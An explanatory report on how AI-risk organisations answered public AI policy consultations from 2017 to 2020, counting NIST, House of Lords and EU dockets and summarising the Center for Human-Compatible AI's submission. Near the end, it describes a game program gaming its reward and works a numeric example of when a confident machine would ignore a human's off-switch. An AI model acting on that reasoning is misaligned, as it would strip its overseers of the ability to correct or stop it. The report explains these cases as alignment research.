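# How AI-risk organisations responded to public consultations on AI policy, 2017–2020

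## What were the AI consultations of 2017–2020, and who are the AI-risk organisations?

A public consultation is an open invitation by a public body to send written views on a policy question or a draft text. Between 2017 and 2020, parliaments, governments and international organisations held a first large round of consultations on artificial intelligence (AI) as they prepared ethical principles, plans for technical standards and, in the European Union, a law. Companies, trade associations, human-rights groups, academics and private citizens responded.

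By then, some research institutes and charities had spent years focused on the risk that advanced AI might escape human control or otherwise cause a catastrophe for humanity as a whole. Commentators on AI policy often say that these AI-risk organisations hardly took part in the consultations. Most of the public bodies published at least some of the responses they received, so this claim can be checked, but the result depends a good deal on which consultations and organisations are counted.

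### How a written consultation works

A consultation begins when a public body publishes a call, with a deadline, an address for submissions, and either a list of questions or a draft. People and organisations send in submissions, and the full public file of them is called the docket. Officials read the submissions, sometimes publish a summary, and then write or revise the text, but they can leave out any suggestion.

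The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement and technical standards, went through nearly the whole sequence in just over three months of 2019. In February 2019, the president had ordered it to plan how federal agencies should engage in AI standards. On 1 May it published a request for information (RFI) in the Federal Register (2019), the US government's official journal. An agency issues an RFI before it has a draft, so respondents can influence what the draft covers. NIST listed 18 topics, including the standards needed for accuracy, security and robustness, and said respondents could raise anything else that would inform the plan. Its page for the *Request for Information about Federal Engagement in Artificial Intelligence Standards* (2019) links to the comments it received.

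On 2 July NIST released the draft plan. *Draft for Public Review* (2019) asked for comments on a set template, which restricted respondents much more than before. Every entry needed a line number, a reason and the exact replacement text, so anyone who thought the plan lacked a whole subject had to present the objection as an edit to a numbered line. Ferguson (2019), in *Comment Template for Draft Plan for Federal Engagement in Developing Technical Standards*, filled in the template for the health-care company Kaiser Permanente. His first entry proposed extra wording at line 122 about standards for single sectors such as health care. The final plan came out in August, as reported in *NIST Releases Plan for Federal Engagement to Develop Technical Standards and Tools* (2019) by the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which had sent NIST a response on behalf of its members.

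The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that supervises federal agencies' spending and rule-making, also consulted on a draft but set neither questions nor a template. In its *Request for Comments on a Draft Memorandum* (2020), OMB invited comments through regulations.gov, the federal website for such submissions, and promised to post them all without change or redaction. The memorandum was to tell agencies how to approach the regulation of AI. According to the copy in StratML's *DRAFT Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications*, it focused on "narrow" AI, meaning systems that perform particular tasks, and did not cover the government's own use of AI. The AI-risk organisations worry most about systems of much more general ability, which were outside the draft's main focus.

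The European Commission prefers to consult by questionnaire. With its White Paper of 19 February 2020, which set out options for regulating AI, it published an online survey on support for AI development, a future regulatory framework, and safety and liability (European Commission, *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence*, 2020). Respondents chose from fixed answers and could add free text and a position paper. In *Response to the European Commission’s consultation on AI*, Belfield, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2020) marked all six of the Commission's listed concerns as very important and argued in prose that security should be added as a seventh.

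The European Commission's summary of replies, *Public consultation on the AI White Paper* (2020), gives percentages for citizens, civil society, academia, business and public authorities, but has no separate category for AI-risk organisations. It lists "loss of control or choice" among further risks that respondents mentioned, without indicating who raised it or what they meant. The percentages should also be read with care, because the Commission usually left out people who had skipped a question. It reports 59% support for its definition of high-risk AI, but only 449 of the 1,215 participants answered that question, so the supporters were about 22% of all participants. On whether new requirements should cover only high-risk applications, the text gives 43% in favour and 31% against, but the chart labels reverse those figures. The submissions themselves are much more reliable evidence of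 what any one organisation asked for.

A UK parliamentary call for evidence gathers material for an inquiry rather than comments on a draft. The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence's *Call for evidence* (2017) contained 11 questions, the first of which was how AI was likely to develop over the next 5, 10 and 20 years. This gave anyone concerned with the long term an unusually broad opportunity to comment. The committee wanted no more than six pages and did not expect an answer to every question. It reserved the right to decide which submissions to accept as evidence and said that it might publish evidence, whereas NIST and OMB undertook to post what they received. The Lords' published evidence may therefore omit some submissions. The committee chose separately whom to invite to speak in person.

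Members of an invited expert group, by contrast, write the text that everyone else comments on. The European Commission called for applications to its High-Level Expert Group in March 2018, in a press release listed in The Wheel's *Feedback Being Sought On Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019). In June it appointed 52 people from academia, business and civil society, according to CLEPA's *High-level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence’s Ethics Guidelines available*. The group published draft ethics guidelines in December, and the Commission's *Stakeholder Consultation on Draft AI Ethics Guidelines* (2018) offered a form for commenting on them section by section. A seat in such a group, or in the OECD's, may well matter more than a submission, but it leaves no record in a consultation's docket.

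### The main calls, with their dates

Seven calls make up the main series. NIST's two count separately, because an organisation could answer either one without the other.

| Who asked | Subject | Opened | Closed | Form | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence | Economic, ethical and social implications of AI | 19 July 2017 | 6 September 2017 | Call for evidence | Committee's report, April 2018 |
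| European Commission, for the High-Level Expert Group | Draft ethics guidelines | 18 December 2018 | 1 February 2019 (at first 18 January) | Comment form by section | Final guidelines, April 2019 |
| NIST | Federal engagement in AI standards | 1 May 2019 | 10 June 2019 (at first 31 May) | RFI | Draft plan, 2 July 2019 |
| NIST | Draft standards plan | 2 July 2019 | 19 July 2019 | Comment template | Final plan, August 2019 |
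| Office of Management and Budget | Draft memorandum on regulating AI | 13 January 2020 | 13 March 2020 | Free-form comment | Final memorandum, 17 November 2020 |
| European Commission | White Paper | 19 February 2020 | 14 June 2020 | Questionnaire and position papers | Summary, November 2020; proposed law, April 2021 |
| UNESCO | Draft recommendation on AI ethics | June 2020 (online form apparently 15 July) | August 2020 (online form apparently 31 July) | Online comments, regional meetings, workshops | Revised draft, 7 September 2020 |

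The UNESCO dates are the least certain. UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) places the whole process between June and August. Computer Weekly (2020) reported that UNESCO's 24 invited experts had published their first text on 15 May and that the public could comment until 31 July. The Business Standard's *Unesco starts global online public consultation on ethics of artificial intelligence* dates the launch of the online form to 15 July. If both press reports are right, the public had about 16 days to comment online, while the White Paper consultation, at the other extreme, stayed open for 116 days.

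Two of the deadlines were extended. NIST granted extra time after several requests, as *Artificial Intelligence Standards* (2019) explains. The Commission also extended its deadline for comments on the ethics guidelines, and *Draft Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2018) confirms the later closing date. A Commission official had tied the original deadline to a meeting between the expert group and member states planned for 22 January, so comments from the last ten days would have missed that discussion if the meeting went ahead on schedule. OMB's process ended with its final memorandum, *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications*, which its director, Vought (2020), dated 17 November.

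These seven consultations are the most prominent calls for comment on AI from public bodies in the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United Nations system over the four years. They are not a complete list, so a response rate calculated from them applies only to the most prominent calls. This report excludes the 2018 call for applications to the High-Level Expert Group because applicants were seeking a seat rather than commenting on a policy.

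### Existential risk and alignment

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of damage from which humanity could never recover. The usual AI example is a system far more capable than its makers that pursues a goal nobody can correct any longer, acquiring money, computers and infrastructure until people permanently lose control of their future. "Global catastrophic risk" is a broader term that also covers disasters that kill a large part of humanity but leave the survivors able to rebuild.

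Alignment means making an AI system pursue what the people it serves intend, even when the objective it was given is wrong or incomplete. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained a program on a boat-racing video game and rewarded it for points, assuming that this would lead it to win races. Instead, the program circled a lagoon, hitting the same targets each time they reappeared, and outscored human players without finishing the course. This fault is harmless in a game, but alignment researchers fear it in a system powerful enough to resist correction. Others in the field doubt that such systems are near or would behave that way.

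Neither term is a reliable guide to what an organisation told a government, and searching the dockets for them would miss relevant requests and return some irrelevant ones. In June 2019 the Center for the Governance of AI wrote to NIST, jointly with the Future of Life Institute and the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, about "AI Safety" and problems in "model specification, oversight, and robustness" (*Developing a Federal AI Standards Engagement Plan*, 2019). Specification, the boat-race problem, concerns whether the written objective matches the intended one. Their letter uses the word "alignment" only for US agreement with international standards bodies. Belfield and colleagues told the Commission about "advanced systems that are difficult to understand and control", in a passage that also covers exploitative work, disinformation and biased hiring.

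### The core list and the wider list

In this report's counts, an AI-risk organisation is a body whose stated purpose includes reducing existential or catastrophic risk from AI, or researching AI alignment. The core list has six organisations that fit this definition with little dispute. The wider list adds five that worked on the same questions, or employed people who did, but had other main purposes.

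| Organisation | What it was at the time | Why its place is open to dispute |
|---|---|---|
| **Core list** | | |
| Future of Humanity Institute, with its Centre for the Governance of AI | Oxford University institute on humanity's long-term prospects; the Centre was its AI policy group | AI was one subject among several, and the Centre signed under its own name, so one institute can look like two |
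| Future of Life Institute | US non-profit that funded research and campaigned on AI and other dangerous technologies | Its campaign against autonomous weapons makes it resemble an ordinary advocacy group |
| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk | Cambridge University research centre | It also studied biological and environmental risks, and its researchers often wrote under their own names |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI | Alignment research centre at the University of California, Berkeley | It did mainly technical research and had no central policy role |
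| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Californian non-profit for mathematical research on alignment | Questions about standards and regulation lay far from its normal work |
| Global Catastrophic Risk Institute | US think tank | Nuclear war and natural disasters were as much its subject as AI |
| **Wider list** | | |
| OpenAI | San Francisco AI laboratory, a non-profit that added a profit-capped company in 2019 | It did alignment research but also developed the technology that governments might regulate |
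| DeepMind | London AI laboratory under Google's ownership | It had a safety team, but Google could answer on its behalf |
| Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence | Research centre across Cambridge, Oxford, Imperial and Berkeley | Much of its work concerned the ethics of existing systems |
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology | Georgetown University think tank, founded in 2019 | National security was its main subject, and it did not exist when the Lords committee called for evidence |
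| The Future Society | Non-profit for AI governance | It worked on AI policy in general, with catastrophic risk as one part |

The organisations' descriptions of themselves do not settle the doubtful cases. In the letter to NIST, the Center for the Governance of AI said its purpose was reducing "global risks in the development of AI", which fits the definition well. In the next paragraph, the Future of Life Institute wrote of "safeguarding life and developing optimistic visions of the future" without mentioning AI, but it stays on the core list because of what it funded and campaigned for. Some readers would take OpenAI and DeepMind off both lists and count them as industry. They are only on the wider list here, so their answers cannot inflate the core list's result.

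Signatures are harder to classify than names. The NIST letter came from two core organisations (the Future of Humanity Institute and the Future of Life Institute), the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, which is on neither list, and "certain researchers" at the Leverhulme Centre (Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Haydn Belfield). It counts as one document in the docket share, the fraction of all submissions that AI-risk organisations sent. In the response rate, the fraction of available calls that an organisation answered, it counts once for each of the two core organisations. Whether the two researchers' signatures count as a response from the Leverhulme Centre is a matter of judgement.

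The same two men signed the White Paper response with several colleagues. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk put it on its website on 15 June 2020, the day after the consultation closed, as the work of "our researchers". In the response, the signatories describe themselves as a group of academics with posts in Valencia, Copenhagen and Cambridge and at the Leverhulme Centre. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk therefore counts as having sent the Commission a detailed reply if responses are attributed by affiliation, but not if they are attributed by signature. Because the core list has only six organisations, that choice changes the core group's response rate for the White Paper by about 17 percentage points.

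## How often did they respond, compared with civil society and industry?

NIST's 2019 request for information drew 91 distinct submissions. The AI-risk organisations on the core list sent two of them, or about 2%, but half of the organisations on that list had signed one. Either figure could mislead if quoted alone, because the first makes these organisations look absent and the second makes them look active.

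### Two measures and what they leave out

The 2% is the share of all submissions officials received that came from AI-risk organisations. A small field cannot have a high share. If all six core organisations had answered NIST separately, they would have sent only 6 of the 95 submissions, or 6%.

The figure of one half is a response rate, which counts organisations rather than documents and suits a short list of named organisations. It does not work for industry as a whole, because nobody can list every company that might have written to NIST. Business groups dominate most of the dockets below, but the great majority of companies interested in AI must have sent nothing. Any response rate for "industry" therefore covers only a few companies that someone selected.

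Neither measure accounts for the length or quality of a submission. The joint response to NIST's draft plan proposed ten edits, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology sent a letter with five recommendations (CSET 2019). Each counts as one submission, as does a comment from a private citizen.

In addition to the rule for joint submissions, several submissions from the same source count as one, except where the text gives the raw number of entries. A submission signed by a centre's researchers but not by the centre itself counts as a response from the centre only in the looser rate. All the rates were calculated from the dockets for this report, not taken from a published study.

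### The 2019 NIST request, entry by entry

NIST's *Comments Received for RFI about Federal Engagement in Artificial Intelligence Standards* lists 97 entries, or 91 after merging repeats. Ron Rudnicki of CUBRC, a research company, appears four times (once with three co-authors), the Software & Information Industry Association three times, and Joshua Kroll, a postdoctoral researcher at Berkeley, twice. James Schoening also appears three times, but for three different bodies, so his entries stay separate here. Merging them would leave 89.

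Four of the 91 responses came from AI-risk organisations. Two were from organisations on the core list. The Center for the Governance of AI and the Future of Life Institute signed the joint letter with two other parties, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI sent a separate submission. The other two came from OpenAI and CSET, which are both on the wider list.

The table sorts the rest by submitter name and shows them alongside the submissions on the draft plan NIST published a month later.

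| Type of submitter | Request, May–June 2019 | Share | Draft plan, July 2019 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 33 | 36.3% | 17 | 39.5% |
| Business associations | 15 | 16.5% | 6 | 14.0% |
| Standards, testing and professional bodies | 14 | 15.4% | 3 | 7.0% |
| Universities, research organisations and think tanks | 9 | 9.9% | 5 | 11.6% |
| Individuals with no organisation given | 8 | 8.8% | 3 | 7.0% |
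| Civil-society groups, other than AI-risk organisations | 4 | 4.4% | 0 | 0% |
| AI-risk organisations, core list | 2 | 2.2% | 1 | 2.3% |
| AI-risk organisations, wider list only | 2 | 2.2% | 1 | 2.3% |
| Government offices and officials | 2 | 2.2% | 7 | 16.3% |
| Unclear from the name | 2 | 2.2% | 0 | 0% |
| **Total** | **91** | | **43** | |

Some of these classifications are debatable. The table counts UL, which tests and certifies products, as a standards body, though it could also be classed as a company. It counts the Center for Data Innovation as a think tank, which others might class as civil society. The two unclear cases are the AI Security Alliance and a body listed only as HISDI. Reclassifying all of these would change some figures by a point or two but would not change the main finding that companies and their associations sent just over half of the submissions (48 of 91).

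Civil society sent four submissions. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and the Center for Democracy & Technology, digital-rights groups that campaign for privacy and civil liberties in the use of technology, sent one each. The other two came from the World Institute on Disability and the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that large technology companies founded and that also has civil-society members. The core AI-risk organisations also sent two, the same number as the digital-rights groups. Business sent 12 submissions for every one from civil society, and would still have sent six for every one if all four AI-risk submissions, including OpenAI's, were counted as civil society.

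How far does the AI-risk share depend on the method of counting?

| Method | Total | Core list | Core and wider lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every entry on NIST's page | 97 | 2 (2.1%) | 4 (4.1%) |
| Repeats merged | 91 | 2 (2.2%) | 4 (4.4%) |
| Schoening's three bodies merged as well | 89 | 2 (2.2%) | 4 (4.5%) |
| Joint letter split among its four signatories | 94 | 3 (3.2%) | 6 (6.4%) |

Repeats hardly affect the AI-risk organisations' share of this docket. The choice of list doubles the share, and counting each signatory of the joint letter separately raises it by almost half. Writing together lowered the organisations' share, because posting the same text separately would have added entries without telling NIST anything new. Trade associations lower industry's share in the same way but on a much larger scale, since one entry can represent hundreds of member companies.

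Three of the six organisations on the core list responded: the Future of Humanity Institute (through its Centre for the Governance of AI), the Future of Life Institute and the Center for Human-Compatible AI. OpenAI and CSET also responded, making 5 of 11 across both lists. The looser rule adds the Leverhulme Centre, and also the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, because the two Leverhulme researchers who signed worked there too. This raises the count to 4 of 6 on the core list and 7 of 11 across both.

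Three other core and wider organisations (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute and The Future Society) had no such link to the docket under their own names and probably did not comment. NIST had promised in its Federal Register notice to post all relevant comments that arrived on time, and later confirmed that it had done so. It even posted one from Silicon Valley Robotics that arrived a week late. DeepMind's case is less certain, because Google commented and may have written for both.

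The original deadline was Friday 31 May, and 65 of the 97 entries on the list carry a later date. Nine of those are dated Monday 3 June and may have arrived over the weekend, so at least 56 came in during the extension, including the joint letter (6 June), the Center for Human-Compatible AI (7 June) and OpenAI (10 June). The Center for Democracy & Technology, Google, Amazon and Microsoft were just as late, while CSET and EPIC met the original deadline. Both core submissions depended on the extension, though some of the late respondents would surely have hurried if NIST had refused the extra time.

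### The draft plan, a month later

When NIST released its draft in July, it gave people 17 days to comment, and the number of comments fell by more than half. NIST's *Public Comments* (2019) lists 43 entries with no repeats, although three come from different parts of the Department of Homeland Security. NIST does not state that the list is complete, but *AI Update* (2019), on the technology-law blog Inside Global Tech, reported that the final plan drew on comments from over 40 organisations. That is close enough to 43 to treat the list as complete.

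The core list had one submission, again a joint one from the same signatories, and CSET sent its own. The core list's submission made up 2.3% of the docket, or 4.7% with CSET's included, almost the same shares as for the request. The response rate fell from 3 of 6 organisations to 2 of 6 because the Center for Human-Compatible AI did not respond this time. The docket shares barely changed because fewer others responded too.

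The share of each group that commented a second time is perhaps the best like-for-like comparison in any of these dockets. Of the 33 companies that had answered the request, 12 also commented on the draft, among them Microsoft, IBM and Intel. Five of the 15 business associations returned, as did two of the four AI-risk submitters, but none of the four civil-society groups did. EPIC and the Center for Democracy & Technology are missing from the July list, as are Google, Amazon and OpenAI. In the July docket, only the joint submission and perhaps CSET's came from organisations that existed to speak for the public rather than for an industry, a profession or a government office.

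The numbers are too small to support a general claim about persistence, but they show that AI-risk organisations were not the ones that lost interest once the work became detailed and dull.

### The House of Lords inquiry

The Lords committee's 2017 inquiry drew a far more varied group of witnesses, including governments (Canada, China, Japan and South Korea), hospitals' and doctors' bodies, law firms, a supper club and many individual academics. UK Parliament's *Lords Artificial Intelligence Committee publishes written evidence* reported 207 pieces of evidence received while the inquiry was still running. The witness list in the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence's *AI in the UK* (2018) contains 223 distinct evidence numbers.

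Those numbers run up to 248, so 25 are missing. The committee may have rejected or merged some of these submissions, or let their senders withdraw them. The list is complete only for published evidence, so an organisation not on it could still have made a submission.

Eight of the 223 documents carry the name of an AI-risk organisation. The Future of Humanity Institute sent one. The Leverhulme Centre's name is on five, two of them jointly with the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. DeepMind sent one, separately from Google, and The Future Society sent one through its AI Initiative at Harvard. The core list accounts for 3 documents (1.3%), and the two lists combined account for 8 (3.6%).

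Digital-rights and civil-liberties groups also sent eight documents. Amnesty International, Article 19, Big Brother Watch, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Liberty and Privacy International each sent one, and medConfidential, which campaigns on medical privacy, sent two.

When repeat submissions are merged, as in the NIST count, the AI-risk organisations and the rights groups are no longer tied. The total falls to 214, with 4 submissions from the AI-risk organisations (1.9%) and 7 from the rights groups (3.3%). Merging made almost no difference to the NIST figures, but here it halves the AI-risk share because the five Cambridge documents, all from one research centre, count as one.

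One more document effectively belongs to the AI-risk field. Beard says in *Lords AI Committee Written Evidence* that he submitted it with input from three colleagues at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a Leverhulme researcher and an academic in New Hampshire. It appears in the witness list under five personal names, without either centre's name, so a search for organisations would miss it and a count of names would include it five times. Including it once brings the AI-risk total to 5 of 214, or 2.3%.

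Two of the six core organisations submitted evidence, both of them British. The four American ones (the Future of Life Institute, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute) did not, and neither did OpenAI. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, in San Francisco, responded, but EPIC and the Center for Democracy & Technology, both in Washington, did not. Google, Microsoft and IBM all submitted evidence, as did two American trade associations, the Information Technology Industry Council and BSA, which represents software companies.

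Some of these organisations had more access than their written submissions indicate. Nick Bostrom, the Future of Humanity Institute's director, was one of three witnesses at the committee's first oral session, and the members visited DeepMind in September 2017. When Parliament announced the first batch of written evidence, it named 12 contributors as examples, including the Future of Humanity Institute and the Leverhulme Centre but no rights group. Officials and peers evidently knew of these research centres.

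### The European dockets and the White House memorandum

The White Paper consultation was much the largest, and it has at least two reported totals. The European Commission counted 1,215 contributions through its online survey and slightly more than 400 position papers, some of which arrived by email. AENEAS's *Public consultation results on the White Paper on AI* (2020), a notice from an electronics-industry association that took part, gives over 1,250 replies. This total is higher because it includes position papers from people who had not filled in the survey, so most of the roughly 400 papers must have come from people who also completed it.

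Two submissions from the AI-risk field are known, one from the Future of Life Institute in its own name and one from Belfield and colleagues as a group of academics. Together they make up 0.16% of the 1,215 contributions and about 0.5% of the position papers. These are minimum figures, because the full feedback, which the European Commission published for download, may well contain others. Even if all 11 organisations on the two lists had written separately, they would have made up less than 1% of the survey total, so share of submissions is an almost uninformative measure for a field this small in a consultation this large.

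The Commission reports that 84% of contributions came from inside the EU. Every organisation on the core list was British or American, and the United Kingdom had left the EU a few weeks before the consultation opened, so they all belonged to the remaining 16%, or roughly 190 contributions.

The figures usually quoted from the Commission's breakdown are about 352 contributions from business and 160 from civil society, though these are less firm than the total. If they are right, business supplied 29% and civil society 13%, a ratio of a little over two to one, compared with 12 to one in the NIST request. Many private citizens also answered the Commission. The Future of Life Institute's *Additional Comments on the “White Paper”* still warned officials that companies and their associations might flood them with objections. It also cited an open letter signed by many researchers, but a count of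 submissions does not include those signatures or the members of a trade association.

Further comparison is difficult because official categories split the AI-risk organisations across several groups. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a UK government advisory body, sorted the 52 responses to its call for evidence on algorithmic bias into 21 from industry, 16 from academia, 10 from civil society, 2 from the public sector and 3 others. Under that scheme, the Future of Humanity Institute would count as academic, the Future of Life Institute as civil society and DeepMind as industry. Three of the six organisations on the core list were university centres, so treating them all as civil society would misclassify half the list.

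There is less evidence about responses to the expert group's draft ethics guidelines. In *Submission of Feedback to the European Commission’s Proposal for a Regulation*, Clarke, Whittlestone and colleagues (2021), who held posts at the Leverhulme Centre, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Universitat Politècnica de València, say their past work included submissions on both the draft guidelines and the White Paper. This is good evidence that the Cambridge researchers submitted at least one response to the draft guidelines, but it doesn't show whether anyone else did. The share of responses from AI-risk organisations cannot be calculated without a reliable total.

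OMB promised to post every comment on its draft memorandum, so regulations.gov should show who replied. This count does not cover that docket, so the rates below do not reflect whether an organisation responded to it.

### Organisation by organisation

In the table, "absent from a complete list" means that the public body published what appears to be a full list and the organisation is not on it. "Not found" means only that no submission has come to light, and the organisation may still have sent one. The two European files were not searched name by name for this table, and companies the size of Google and Microsoft very likely replied even where they are marked "not found". "Through researchers" means that a centre's staff signed but the centre did not. The final column uses only the three complete lists, with the looser figure in brackets where it differs.

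| Organisation | House of Lords, 2017 | NIST request, 2019 | NIST draft plan, 2019 | Draft ethics guidelines, 2018–19 | White Paper, 2020 | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Core list** | | | | | | |
| Future of Humanity Institute | responded | responded jointly | responded jointly | not found | not found | 3 of 3 |
| Future of Life Institute | absent from a complete list | responded jointly | responded jointly | not found | responded | 2 of 3 |
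| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk | responded jointly | through researchers | through researchers | through researchers | through researchers | 1 of 3 (3 of 3) |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI | absent from a complete list | responded | absent from a complete list | not found | not found | 1 of 3 |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | absent from a complete list | absent from a complete list | absent from a complete list | not found | not found | 0 of 3 |
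| Global Catastrophic Risk Institute | absent from a complete list | absent from a complete list | absent from a complete list | not found | not found | 0 of 3 |
| **Wider list** | | | | | | |
| OpenAI | absent from a complete list | responded | absent from a complete list | not found | not found | 1 of 3 |
| DeepMind | responded | absent from a complete list | absent from a complete list | not found | not found | 1 of 3 |
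| Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence | responded | through researchers | through researchers | through researchers | through researchers | 1 of 3 (3 of 3) |
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology | not yet founded | responded | responded | not found | not found | 2 of 2 |
| The Future Society | responded | absent from a complete list | absent from a complete list | not found | not found | 1 of 3 |
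| **Digital-rights groups** | | | | | | |
| EPIC | absent from a complete list | responded | absent from a complete list | not found | not found | 1 of 3 |
| Center for Democracy & Technology | absent from a complete list | responded | absent from a complete list | not found | not found | 1 of 3 |
| Electronic Frontier Foundation | responded | absent from a complete list | absent from a complete list | not found | not found | 1 of 3 |
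| **Companies and associations** | | | | | | |
| Google | responded | responded | absent from a complete list | not found | not found | 2 of 3 |
| Microsoft | responded | responded | responded | not found | not found | 3 of 3 |
| IBM | responded | responded | responded | not found | not found | 3 of 3 |
| Amazon | absent from a complete list | responded | absent from a complete list | not found | not found | 1 of 3 |
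| Information Technology Industry Council | responded | responded | responded | not found | not found | 3 of 3 |
| BSA | responded | responded | responded | not found | not found | 3 of 3 |

The final column adds up to 7 responses out of a possible 18 (39%) for the core organisations. For both lists together, the total is 13 out of 32 (41%), leaving out the Lords for CSET, which could not have responded. Under the looser rule, the two rates rise to 50% and 53%. The three digital-rights groups gave 3 of a possible 9 responses (33%), the four companies 9 of 12 (75%) and the two associations all 6.

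The groups are too small for the gap between 39% and 33% to be meaningful. One more letter from EPIC would have put the digital-rights groups ahead. The result also depends on which organisations are compared. EPIC and the Center for Democracy & Technology are natural examples partly because their names are in the NIST docket. The American Civil Liberties Union is on none of the three lists, and adding it would lower the digital-rights rate to 25%. The companies' lead is wider and harder to dismiss, although it too rests on a few very large firms with permanent government-affairs staff. Amazon responded no more often than the Center for Human-Compatible AI. Google and Amazon may also have let a trade association respond to the draft plan for them, an option that a research centre rarely has.

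Response rates varied widely around the average for the six core organisations. The Future of Humanity Institute and the Future of Life Institute account for five of the seven responses, and two organisations account for none. Five of the seven responses were joint. If the core organisations had not signed one another's letters, they would have needed considerably more staff time to reach even 39%.

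Distance also explains part of the pattern. Counting only consultations in each organisation's own country raises the core list's rate to 5 of 10. Both British members wrote to the Lords, and the four American members sent NIST three of a possible eight responses. The rate stays at a third (2 of 6) for the digital-rights groups, all of which are American, and at three quarters (6 of 8) for the four companies.

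Adding the two European columns and counting "not found" as "did not respond" would cut the core list's strict rate from 39% to 27% (8 of 30), without any new evidence about who stayed silent. Microsoft's rate would fall further, from 100% to 60% (3 of 5).

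## What did they ask United States agencies to include?

A technical standard is an agreed document on how to make, test, measure or describe something. In 2019 NIST asked which standards AI needed. An organisation that feared AI would pursue the wrong goal had to express that concern in text that a drafting committee could use. The AI-risk organisations did this fairly well when writing about explanations, reviews and forecasts, but less well when writing about the goals of AI systems.

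This section sorts the organisations' requests by subject, under three headings. "Objective" covers the goal a system pursues and whether its results are what people want. "Robustness" covers whether the system still works as intended in unfamiliar conditions or under attack. "Process" covers what people do around the system, such as documenting, explaining, reviewing, buying or funding it. Some requests fall under more than one heading. A request counts as "draftable" if it told a committee what to check or record and roughly how. The choice of heading and the "draftable" label are both this report's judgements, and another reader could reasonably classify several requests differently.

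### The case against fixed objectives

NIST first asked about existing AI standards. The Center for Human-Compatible AI replied that the whole field shared one, which it called the "standard model". In this model, people give a machine an explicit objective, and the machine achieves it as well as it can. A route planner minimises cost, a game-playing program maximises its chance of winning, and an image classifier minimises its errors. Control theory, statistics and operations research use the same model.

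The center considered this a mistake. It argued that outside games and laboratory problems, people cannot write down everything they care about, and may not know some of their preferences until they have lived with the results. The written objective would therefore be wrong somewhere, and a machine optimising it could do any amount of harm. As an example, the center told NIST that social media algorithms that learn to maximise clicks had already caused very serious harm to society, though it cited no study for this. It expected the damage to grow as machines became more capable.

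Engineers routinely fix an objective after seeing what it does, and this works when mistakes are visible and reversible. The center's argument is strongest when mistakes are hard to see or undo, for instance when a product changes the habits of millions of people before anyone measures the effect.

As an alternative, the center described the assistance game, a mathematical model of a machine that helps a person. The machine has the same payoff as the person but is initially uncertain what that payoff is. The center told NIST that such a machine provably defers to the person and will let the person switch it off.

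A small example shows why. The numbers are the author's own, not the center's. A machine that runs a warehouse could cut the ventilation overnight to save power. If the stock can stand the heat, the plan is worth 40 to the manager. If the stock spoils, the manager loses 60. The machine puts the chance of the good outcome at 70%. The manager knows the stock and can either let the plan go ahead or switch the machine off. The machine has three options, with these expected payoffs:

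- Act at once: 0.7 × 40 − 0.3 × 60 = 10
- Switch itself off: 0
- Wait for the manager to decide: 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 0 = 28

Waiting is best, because the manager's switch removes the 30% chance of losing 60. The machine and the manager have the same payoff, so disabling the switch would give the machine an expected loss of 18.

Now suppose the machine is certain that the plan is worth 40. Acting and waiting both give 40, so the switch has no value to it, and even the slightest loss from delay makes acting at once the better choice. If the machine is wrong, the stock spoils. The center described the standard model as this special case, in which the machine starts with perfect knowledge of what the person wants.

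The result is weaker if the manager makes mistakes. If the manager decides wrongly in a fraction *e* of cases, waiting is worth 28 − 46*e*, which beats acting at once as long as *e* is below about 39%. If the machine has learned enough to put the good outcome at 95%, acting is worth 35 and waiting is worth 38 − 41*e*, so the machine does better by ignoring the switch once the manager is wrong more than about 7% of the time. Ignoring the switch does no harm if the machine's confidence is justified, but a person who wants the switch as protection against unjustified confidence gets less from the argument. A machine that gives spoiled stock zero probability gains nothing by waiting. The center acknowledged part of this problem, telling NIST that its current research was extending the model to human imperfection and to several people and machines at once.

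The center explained the assistance game in its answer to NIST's question about existing standards, but did not include it in its list of the new standards it wanted. The assistance game was part of an unfinished research programme, and a standards committee could have done little with it. An official who read only the list would have missed the clearest account of alignment in any of these submissions.

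### Side effects, user studies and publication

The first standard on the center's list, a published deliberation of side effects, would require American and foreign institutions deploying an AI system in the United States to publish an account of its possible negative or otherwise significant effects on individuals and society. The center reasoned that developers understand a product earlier and better than outsiders do, yet the public expects them only to advertise its benefits. It pointed to drug companies, which must establish safety as well as efficacy, and to construction projects, which file environmental impact reports.

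The center wanted researchers to face a similar expectation, with funders rewarding frank discussion of risks and punishing concealment. The National Science Foundation, which funds much American university research, asked applicants about the benefits of their work to society but not about the harms. The center's three proposals came closest to addressing catastrophic risk when it compared AI with experiments that make disease organisms more dangerous and with cheap ways to enrich uranium, and advised NIST to anticipate AI systems with comparable risks.

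A committee could have drafted a template for such reports, but NIST does not regulate companies, so publishing them would have been voluntary. A developer with something to hide might also write a bland report.

User cohort audits would be harder to evade. For any AI-based software with enough American users, an independent auditor would run a controlled study of its effects on them. The center gave the example of studies lasting one month, one year, three years and ten years. Auditors would ask whether users regretted using the software, whether they could stop, whether their memory, attention or literacy changed, and whether they worked better or worse with other people. To separate cause from correlation, the company could advertise to randomly chosen people, so that the auditor could compare otherwise similar groups.

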